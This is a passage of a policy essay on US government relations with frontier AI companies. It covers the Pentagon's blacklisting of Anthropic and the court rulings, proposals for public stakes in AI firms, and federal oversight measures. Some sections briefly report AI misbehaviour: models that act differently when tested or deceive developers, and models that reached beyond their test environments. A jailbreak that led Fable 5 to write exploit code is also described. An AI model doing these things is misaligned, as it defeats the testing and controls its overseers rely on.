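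Judges now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He argued that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. Truman's seizure fell into the last category, because in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

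A presidential order to hand over Claude's weights, with no statute behind it, would closely resemble Truman's order to seize the steel mills. But *Youngstown* gives a company much less protection when the president can point to a statute. The 1948 draft law still lets him take over plants that refuse certain military orders, though nobody knows whether that provision could apply to an AI model. A frightened Congress could also pass a law within a week authorizing a seizure, which would remove much of the company's protection and leave compensation as its main claim.

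The decision also gives little guidance on pressure short of seizure. Anthropic brought a separation-of-powers claim against the president's order that agencies drop the company, but Lin rejected it, even though she ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything else.

### The blacklist

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept the Pentagon's terms. The next afternoon, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company didn't help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

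Anthropic stood to lose far more than a contract if that sentence was applied literally. Amazon's cloud business serves the military and also sells access to Claude. If Amazon and other large contractors had obeyed, Anthropic could have lost much of its computing power and its access to many customers. Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a broad ban. The formal designation he signed on March 3 was narrower and excluded Anthropic from the department's systems and from contractors' work on them.

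The Treasury, the State Department, Veterans Affairs and other agencies still cut off Claude within about a week. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with the company, and one partner switched to a rival's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic, which was seeking a court order, estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government countered that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin had by then suspended the penalties at issue in her court, so the growth doesn't show how they would have affected revenue.

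The government kept trying to do business with Anthropic after calling it a threat. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Claude Mythos.

OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic, according to Texas Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). By June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports. But a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, according to the docket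 in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In July, OpenAI published principles stating that its Pentagon contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These sound much like the limits the department punished Anthropic for keeping. Perhaps the wording leaves the department more freedom than the summary suggests. Amodei, in a leaked memo to his staff, called the safety arrangements in OpenAI's original deal "safety theater". Or perhaps the department objected more to Anthropic's public defiance than to the limits themselves, which is roughly what Lin concluded.

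### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic's challenge under that law went to Lin in California. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges to designations under it go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

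On March 26, Lin suspended the measures before her, 27 days after the social media posts. On April 8, three appeals judges refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of their order, they weighed a financial loss to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

In her final ruling, on August 27, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair chance to respond and broken the procurement law it relied on. The government's whole case rested on a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. By the summer, government lawyers had conceded that Anthropic didn't have the access to deployed models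 that this would require. They argued instead that the department could no longer trust the company, partly because of what it had told the press. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. She permanently blocked the penalties but left the department free to choose another supplier.

The administration was divided. In early September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

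On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the newer law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks manipulates its design and operation, whatever the supplier's motive. He found the department's worry that a defense system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed reasonable, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

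The two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, because they apply different laws, but the judges also saw the facts differently. The majority pointed out that Claude had refused some requests from government users. Lin had examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Her view of the current Claude Gov seems better supported, but the majority has a stronger point about future models, since Anthropic could train its limits into the next version.

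Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and most safety training works by changing what a model will do. If such training counts as manipulation regardless of motive under the majority's reading, a defense secretary could designate almost any developer whose safeguards get in his way. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also warns that the government could use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. She wrote that Congress had been thinking of things like sabotage by foreign adversaries.

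On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That seems doubtful, since the ruling lets the Pentagon blacklist an American company over its safety restrictions. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

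Anthropic therefore entered December 2026 with one designation permanently enjoined and the other still in force. In practice, the one in force matters more to contractors, who must keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the government only had to win once. Yet on December 1, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted cybersecurity teams across the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud.

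### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but the public did not elect Amodei. If every supplier adds its own limits, military policy will depend partly on which company won the contract and what its executives believe at the time. The limits also create practical problems. Michael said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time, but a commander under fire can hardly wait for a company's answer. Officials also cannot simply inspect a model to see what its maker has trained into it. Justice Department lawyers told Lin that these systems are too large and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware.

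Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, defended the Pentagon on similar grounds. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objected to a supplier taking on critical work and then reserving control over lawful military uses of its technology.

Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It argued that the maker of a product knows how it fails, and that a lawful weapon can still select the wrong target. The law also lags behind what AI can do, so "lawful" may cover surveillance that no legislature has considered. The executive initially decides what counts as lawful, sometimes in secret. And a seller who states its terms openly and offers to leave doesn't have a veto, because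 the buyer can go elsewhere. In February, Hegseth said he had many other suppliers.

Despite the insults, these two positions overlap. Both sides accept that the Pentagon may refuse to buy Claude, and Thayer accepts that Anthropic may refuse to sell it. The government's argument about accountability is a strong reason to end the contract and find a supplier that accepts its terms, but a much weaker reason to forbid a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude in its accounts department, or to remove Claude from the Treasury. The majority in Washington didn't have to defend those wider measures because only the narrower designation was before it.

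### What the refusal left in place

The dispute didn't reduce the number of independent frontier developers. Anthropic went on releasing models, and its rivals took over some of its military work. The number might have fallen if the ban on "any commercial activity" had survived, because training frontier models requires chips and cloud services, and most of the firms that provide these at scale have military customers.

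Anthropic was able to refuse and has so far survived doing so. This was easier than it might be for another company because Anthropic had large commercial revenue, other parts of the government still wanted its product, and the Pentagon had substitutes. A small developer that relied on military contracts would find it harder to refuse on principle. A developer with no equal might also find it harder, since a government that can't buy the same thing elsewhere has more reason to compel it. The case is also evidence only about refusing to supply a finished model on the buyer's terms, because nobody ordered Anthropic to build something it thought unsafe.

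Outside inspection was limited throughout the dispute. The department and its cloud providers test each Claude model before deploying it, but no outsider has a comparable way to check the department, and Anthropic can't see whether the department respects the contract. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued, and Lin could then check Michael's four-page memo against how the technology works. But Lin was reviewing a procurement decision, and the ability to do that doesn't equip a court to detect a misaligned model.

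Lin suspended the measures before her within a month, but the designation under the newer law has been in force since March and has no end date. Hegseth or a successor could withdraw it, the full appeals court could strike it down, or Congress could narrow the law. Anthropic would still have its staff and control its model weights, so it could benefit from a reversal. The effect on other companies may be harder to reverse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and if a developer quietly drops a safeguard to avoid a dispute, there is no order for a court to overturn.

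## Proposals for public ownership of AI companies

The Pentagon pressured Anthropic as a customer, without owning any of it. In the same year, politicians and some AI executives began to discuss whether the public should own part of AI companies. OpenAI talked about giving the government 5 percent of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to hold half of every large AI company, with voting rights. The journalist Spencer Ackerman called for full nationalization.

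Proponents of public ownership differed in their reasons as well as in the size of the stake they proposed. Some wanted ordinary Americans to share in the profits, and some companies hoped public shareholders would make them less unpopular. Others wanted the state to keep the country ahead of its rivals or to control a dangerous technology. Only the last two are national security reasons. The case for the small stakes that OpenAI and the White House discussed in 2026 rests mostly on the first two.

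### The Intel precedent

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. PYMNTS reported that the government paid by converting grants from the Biden years into shares, and that this made it Intel's largest shareholder. Intel announced that the ownership would be passive. The government got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with the company's directors on most matters.

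The government votes its Intel shares, nearly always as the board recommends, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described them as non-voting, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025). This protects Intel's leadership, because if every shareholder takes part, opponents of the board need about 55.5 percent of the other shares to win, instead of a bare majority. The government also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories. The warrant lets the government discourage that decision, which Washington cared about, without having a board seat.

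Although the government's stake in Intel is passive, documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that it pressured the company to accept these terms. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, quotes materials prepared for Intel's board, which say a Commerce Department lawyer told the company's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The materials also included advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the benefits of having a friend in the administration. The full meeting notes remain under seal, so the government's side may be missing, but the account is consistent with what happened in public. A few weeks before the deal, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan said of the government's money, "I don't need the grant", according to Reuters' *Intel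 warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025).

The investment had made a large profit on paper by October 2026, when the stake was worth about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. By then the government had announced 43 deals for shares or warrants, and no court had tested the legal authority for many of their structures. The profit made the next proposal easier to argue for, though it doesn't show that the policy worked, since chip shares in general had risen.

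### OpenAI's offer

The idea of a government stake in OpenAI seems to have come from the company itself. Sam Altman, its chief executive, first proposed it in 2025, according to a CNBC report cited in Engadget's *Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake in OpenAI*. In April 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. In June, Trump confirmed the talks about a stake and said such an arrangement "could be a beautiful thing", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026).

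In July, the Financial Times reported a proposal for OpenAI to give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, and for other American AI companies to give similar stakes, according to Egypt Independent's *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. A person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary in Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). The talks may not have gone much further, since Trump answered "I might" when TIME later asked him about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic hadn't discussed government ownership with the administration.

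In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke estimate that 5 percent stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia would be worth about $800 billion in total. That would amount to a one-time payment of a little over $2,300 per American, and they consider the sum far too small to fix the government's finances. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which pays for spending out of its returns.

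OpenAI also needed the government's permission to release its most powerful models widely, and in July the White House was still deciding when to allow it. Investors told Axios that the offer looked like a public relations stunt or a way to win favour with the administration. Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) describes the stake as a cut that Trump demands in return for not attacking the companies. Altman apparently proposed the OpenAI stake himself, so that description probably fits Intel better. Either way, the offer has little to do with China or with dangerous models.

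Axios reports that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the Intel purchase relied on a law about chip subsidies. That would at least give Congress a chance to attach conditions.

### What a 5 percent stake would let a government do

Suppose an invented company, Calder AI, is worth $1 trillion and gives the Treasury 5 percent of its shares, worth $50 billion, without voting rights. The Treasury can collect dividends if Calder pays any, sell the shares, or receive its portion of the price if someone buys the company. Like other shareholders, it can sue if the directors enrich themselves at Calder's expense. But it can't choose a director or order Calder to build a military model, remove a safeguard, delay a release, admit inspectors or hand over the model weights. Voting rights would add little control, because a 5 percent shareholder loses any contested vote unless many others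 join it.

But the government is also Calder's customer and its regulator. Suppose it buys $3 billion of AI from Calder each year, and a federal office decides whether Calder may release its next model. The office's staff find that the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and they want a three-month delay. If Calder's shares fall 10 percent in response, the Treasury loses $5 billion on paper, a direct loss it would not have faced before it owned the shares.

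The federal government spends $5 billion in about six hours, so the money alone shouldn't sway it, but the politics might. Axios mentions the possibility of putting the shares into savings accounts for American households. Millions of voters would then see the cost of the delay on their statements, but they wouldn't see a disaster that it prevented.

Suppose an official wants Calder to loosen a safeguard. The government's shares give him no say, but he can decline to renew the company's contract or delay the application for its next release. His power comes almost entirely from the government's roles as customer and regulator, which predate its stake in Calder. The stake gives the government a reason to be lenient with Calder, and perhaps stricter with competitors in which it owns nothing. OpenAI's idea that every leading company should contribute would remove that favouritism, but the government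 would then profit from being lenient with all of them.

A similar conflict already exists in the chip trade, where the government restricts sales for national security reasons but now earns money when it permits them. In December 2025 the administration let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China in exchange for a 25 percent cut, according to *Trump says he talked Nvidia’s board into reinstating Jensen Huang* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

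Kalash's *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (2026) is the most careful attempt to deal with these conflicts. Kalash supports small public stakes because AI companies are asking societies to trust them with courts, schools and defence when much of the public doesn't trust them at all. A company that gives up some of its shares could also escape harsher treatment later. But he worries that companies would use the stake to win lenient treatment from politicians, and that a state would investigate a company less aggressively if it owned part of it.

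So he wants legal barriers between the government's roles. A separate fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI could control it. The law would cap or suspend the fund's voting rights. The fund would either have no board seats or give them to independent trustees with a narrow financial task. Its stake would not protect a company from competition law, liability or safety rules, or entitle the company to a rescue. The government would buy AI through open tenders and have no special power over models' outputs.

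These barriers would stop the government from exerting influence as a shareholder, but an episode at Nvidia suggests that its other means of influence matter more. In November 2026 the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down after revelations about his relationship with a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's chair said the board didn't intend to bring him back. Trump and other senior officials then spent a weekend lobbying for Huang, and the directors unanimously reinstated him 11 days after he had left. "I convinced them," Trump told CNBC. Osmonbekov reports that Trump had assured the board that his administration wouldn't punish Nvidia for possible violations of export controls or securities laws if it rehired Huang.

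The government owned no Nvidia shares when Trump offered the directors leniency from the regulators, so no restriction on shares would have prevented the offer. He later said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake as well, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Kalash also asks for independent regulators and courts to enforce general laws, which would probably protect companies better than the limits on voting. This is also the hardest part of his plan to get, since a president who likes making deals would have to give up his best leverage.

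### Votes for the public

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to have votes in the biggest AI companies and use them. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on these companies' stock, payable in shares (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). According to the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, it would apply to companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts and override their bylaws on issuing new shares. Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

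An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast half of the shareholder votes, just enough to block any proposal that needs a majority. This would usually be enough to pass a proposal too, since many shareholders never vote. The president would nominate the commission's seven members from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

Sanders gives two reasons. First, he argues that companies trained AI on the collective knowledge of humanity, so humanity should share in the wealth. His office puts the fund's value at $7 trillion, enough to pay each person more than $1,000 a year. Second, he says Americans "must have the ability to slow it down" and a handful of billionaires shouldn't decide the future of the technology. This second argument concerns national security in the broad sense of protecting people from a dangerous technology, but it doesn't depend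 on rivalry with China and might well conflict with it.

With half the votes at every large American developer, the commission could make them all pause together, which could solve the problem Aschenbrenner saw for a company that delays alone. The number of developers wouldn't necessarily fall, and the bill would require companies with both AI and other businesses to separate them. But four commissioners could decide for all of these developers, so anyone who wanted to speed up the whole industry, whether a president, a lobbyist or a manipulative AI, would need to win over only those four.

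The two aims also conflict. If the commission slowed development and the fund lost 10 percent of its value, the loss would be $700 billion, or roughly $2,000 for every American. The dividend would be smaller the next year, and voters would blame the commission. The commission would probably restrain the companies better if nobody's income depended on their share price.

A golden share would give the state a veto without requiring it to own half the stock. The Trump administration obtained veto rights over some decisions at U.S. Steel when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. Kim notes in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that some people now want governments to have such a veto over AI companies when public safety is threatened. A veto addresses the danger better than profit sharing does, because it lets the state stop a release without giving it a financial incentive to allow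 one. Its value depends on who decides what threatens public safety. An administration that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk over two usage limits might define such threats broadly.

### Full takeover

The argument over full nationalization is mostly about security. Altman stirred the debate during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic when he said he had long thought it "might be better" for the government to build AGI, according to Futurism. He added that he didn't know, and that it didn't seem very likely on the current trajectory. He was not proposing nationalization. In July he wrote that the labs should develop the technology while citizens and their representatives make the rules, which describes regulation of private companies.

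Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, warned the AI industry at an investors' summit that the government will nationalize its technology if it takes everyone's white-collar jobs and also refuses to work with the military. This political forecast is plausible, because job losses would anger voters just as the refusal angered the generals, and the companies would have few allies left. But Palantir sells software to the military, so Karp gains if other companies conclude that cooperation is their only protection. His warning also does not cover whether a nationalized industry would be safer.

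Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that it is wrong to leave a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He points to people inside the companies who take the danger seriously, such as Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and continues to work at Anthropic as a senior researcher. Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic that would let regulators block models risking more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. He unfairly treats this as permission to kill up to 50 people, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't legalize the harm below it.

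He argues more persuasively that almost no one outside the companies can see inside them well enough to tell an "extinction machine" from a fraud. This is a strong argument for giving inspectors access to the models. It supports nationalization only if the state would show the public more than the companies do, but a state that regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction would probably classify nearly everything about it.

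Higdon's *The CEO and the Spy* uses the Nvidia affair to argue for public control, on the grounds that private ownership puts security matters beyond democratic oversight. But intelligence officials had reportedly briefed Trump on Huang's relationship in 2025 and he chose not to act, a decision that would still have been his if Nvidia had been publicly owned.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer rejects both government takeovers of AI companies and small government stakes in them. He thinks both proposals share the premise that AI is too important to leave to competition and decentralized experiments. He sees markets as a way of discovering which ideas work. A government that co-owned AI systems would have to decide which companies to support and which technical approaches to pursue, and it could also threaten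 free speech. He prefers broad taxes to share the wealth and general rules to deal with the risks.

This argument is persuasive against a full takeover, and it applies to safety as well as to products, since several companies are likely to try more ways of controlling a model than one agency would. A 5 percent nonvoting stake wouldn't force officials to choose between technical approaches, though the pressure on Intel's board suggests that Thierer is right to distrust the word "partnership". His alternatives fully meet the demand for shared profits, but they address the fear of dangerous technology only if there are inspectors who can enforce the general rules.

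David Sacks criticized the companies from the opposite side to Ackerman. In October 2025, as Trump's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it. If he was right, the companies' warnings are a poor reason for the state to seize them. A month later he ruled out a federal bailout, reasoning that the country had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed. That reasoning works if one company fails, but Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* describes companies that invest in their own customers and share one another's debts, so several could get into trouble together. The government might then become an owner without planning to, as it did with General Motors, on whose shares it lost roughly $10 billion.

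### National developers in other democracies

Governments outside the United States mostly want their own AI industries and use public money to build them. India's government may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, one of the country's leading AI companies, according to reports that Kalash cites. The IndiaAI Mission gives domestic developers public funding and access to computing power, and a stake would give the state a return on that support. The motive is partly financial and partly a wish to avoid depending on foreign AI, which is a much milder security concern than fear of losing a race to AGI.

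France has moved closer to a single national developer. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, owns a minority stake in Mistral AI, and its ministry of the armed forces has an agreement to use the company's models. In late 2025, Japan's government was planning to spend about ¥1 trillion over five years on a new company that would build a large domestic model, with SoftBank and Preferred Networks among its backers. Britain has instead set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit that backs a range of companies. An American company owns Britain's most famous laboratory, Google DeepMind.

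Choosing a national developer has a different effect in these countries than a merger would have in the United States, because none of them had several frontier companies to combine. A successful Mistral would increase the number of independent developers worldwide, even if the French state could pressure it.

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry selected five teams, led by Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research, and offered them chips and data to build Korean models. It planned to eliminate teams in stages until about two remained, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry decides who gets public computing power, but it doesn't own the winners, and the eliminated teams may keep building models with their own money.

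## Federal coordination without a merger: the Genesis Mission, the White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

While politicians argued about who should own the AI companies, the Trump administration expanded its role in frontier AI without buying or merging any developer. Between November 2025 and November 2026, it started a science programme, offered to test models before release, forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models for about 18 days, signed a voluntary accord with six companies and put the director of national intelligence in charge of a task force.

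On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is "super intelligence", which researchers had long used for AI much smarter than people. American officials now use it for AI in general, so the Super Intelligence Force is not a project to build superintelligence. Officials had 60 days to propose a federal definition, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports.

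### The Genesis Mission

On November 24, 2025, Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI for scientific research. In the order, he compared the effort in urgency and ambition with the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the programme, and several of the department's laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project.

The department was to link the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform. Scientists would use it to train models for particular fields, such as nuclear fusion or biotechnology, and AI agents would help them test hypotheses and plan experiments. Trump gave the department 60 days to name at least 20 problems worth tackling and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. According to the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the mission includes 15 federal agencies, along with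 companies, universities and the laboratories.

The order funded nothing by itself, because only Congress can appropriate money. In December 2025 the department announced about $320 million of initial investments. Berg and Ho's figure for spending in the Manhattan Project's peak year, scaled to today's economy, is nearly 400 times as large. The comparison somewhat understates Genesis's resources, since the laboratories already own some of the world's fastest computers, but it shows roughly how far the budget fell short of the order's language.

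In the same month, 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and Nvidia, signed agreements to take part. They joined as separate partners and continued to compete. The mission doesn't authorize any official to tell them which general-purpose models to train. It also doesn't assign the national laboratories to inspect frontier models, although their scientists have the security clearances and secure computers that inspectors would need.

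The language may still have an effect. The White House opens its website on these programmes with the words "America is in a race for Super Intelligence" and promises to win it. An official in Beijing who read this but not the budget could reasonably conclude that the United States had begun the crash programme that the US-China Commission asked for in 2024.

### The June order on frontier models

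Six months later, Trump turned to frontier models themselves. Claude Mythos had made officials worry about what criminals and foreign governments would do with such a model. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that mostly told agencies to strengthen their own defences. They had to speed up protection of military and civilian networks, hire more security specialists, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could share newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. Trump also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

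Under the part about developers, a company can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA) measures the model's hacking ability with classified tests, and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The company and the government can also choose those partners together, which gives officials some say over which banks or power companies get the new defences first.

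Companies can decline all of this. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. The administration considered mandatory reviews but dropped them, the Miami Herald reported, and earlier drafts gave the government 90 days of access. A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity* interprets the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials who cared most about national security and those who opposed regulation. Even so, Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls the order the administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI.

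The tests are relevant to a takeover, since hacking could let an AI bypass Congress and the courts. But they measure a model's capabilities, not its goals, so a model that hacks well may still be obedient, and one that deceives its developers may get only an average score. The NSA shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", but the order doesn't give Congress, independent researchers or the public any right to see them.

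### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed this voluntary scheme, his administration imposed compulsory restrictions on Anthropic. The company had released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, along with Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners. On June 12, it received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that day, the company complained that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

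The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead attributed the controls to the way the company had responded to the problem.

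Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look small, but it gave details that others could check, and it reported that researchers at the federal testing centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The accusation against it is harder to assess because the official who made it spoke anonymously and the directive contained no details. On the evidence available, the government probably overreacted, though it may not have known on the first evening how minor the jailbreak was.

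The controls ended in a negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments Anthropic published include earlier government access to models and their safeguards, quick notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The headline of *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the result as a "fragile truce".

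The directive didn't contradict the wording of the June order. Trump's clause only keeps officials from citing that part of the order as authority for a licensing system, and export control law is older and separate. But the result looked a lot like licensing, because Anthropic withdrew a product, changed it and made promises before officials allowed it back. Developers invited to share their next model voluntarily will remember this.

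The episode was also reassuring in one respect: the government stopped a deployed model within hours, as it would want to do if a model turned out to be misaligned. It could do so because customers reach Fable 5 through computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners control. Nobody could recall an open-weight model this way. The directive also applied only to foreigners, so it wouldn't have contained a model that threatened its own American developers.

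### The White House Accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out much of the computing power that frontier developers use, are not on the list.

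The accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The companies promised four layers of control. First, they will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release, and make sure that the models don't hack into other systems. The promise about hacking followed disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that their models had reached beyond their test environments. Second, an internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes what it finds. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. Fourth, an independent board committee will receive reports from all of these people and see that the company acts on them.

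This is the only federal measure of the period that deals explicitly with alignment. Monitoring during training is particularly useful because a model can do damage inside a company before anyone decides to release it. The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could help one company learn from another's failures. None of the four layers commits a company to pause when an auditor finds a serious problem, although some signatories had paused training on their own that year.

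The weakness is in the third layer. Business Standard points out that the accord creates neither a government-appointed auditor nor a standard testing method. A company can therefore choose its own auditor, negotiate what the auditor sees, and hire a different one the next year if the first is too critical.

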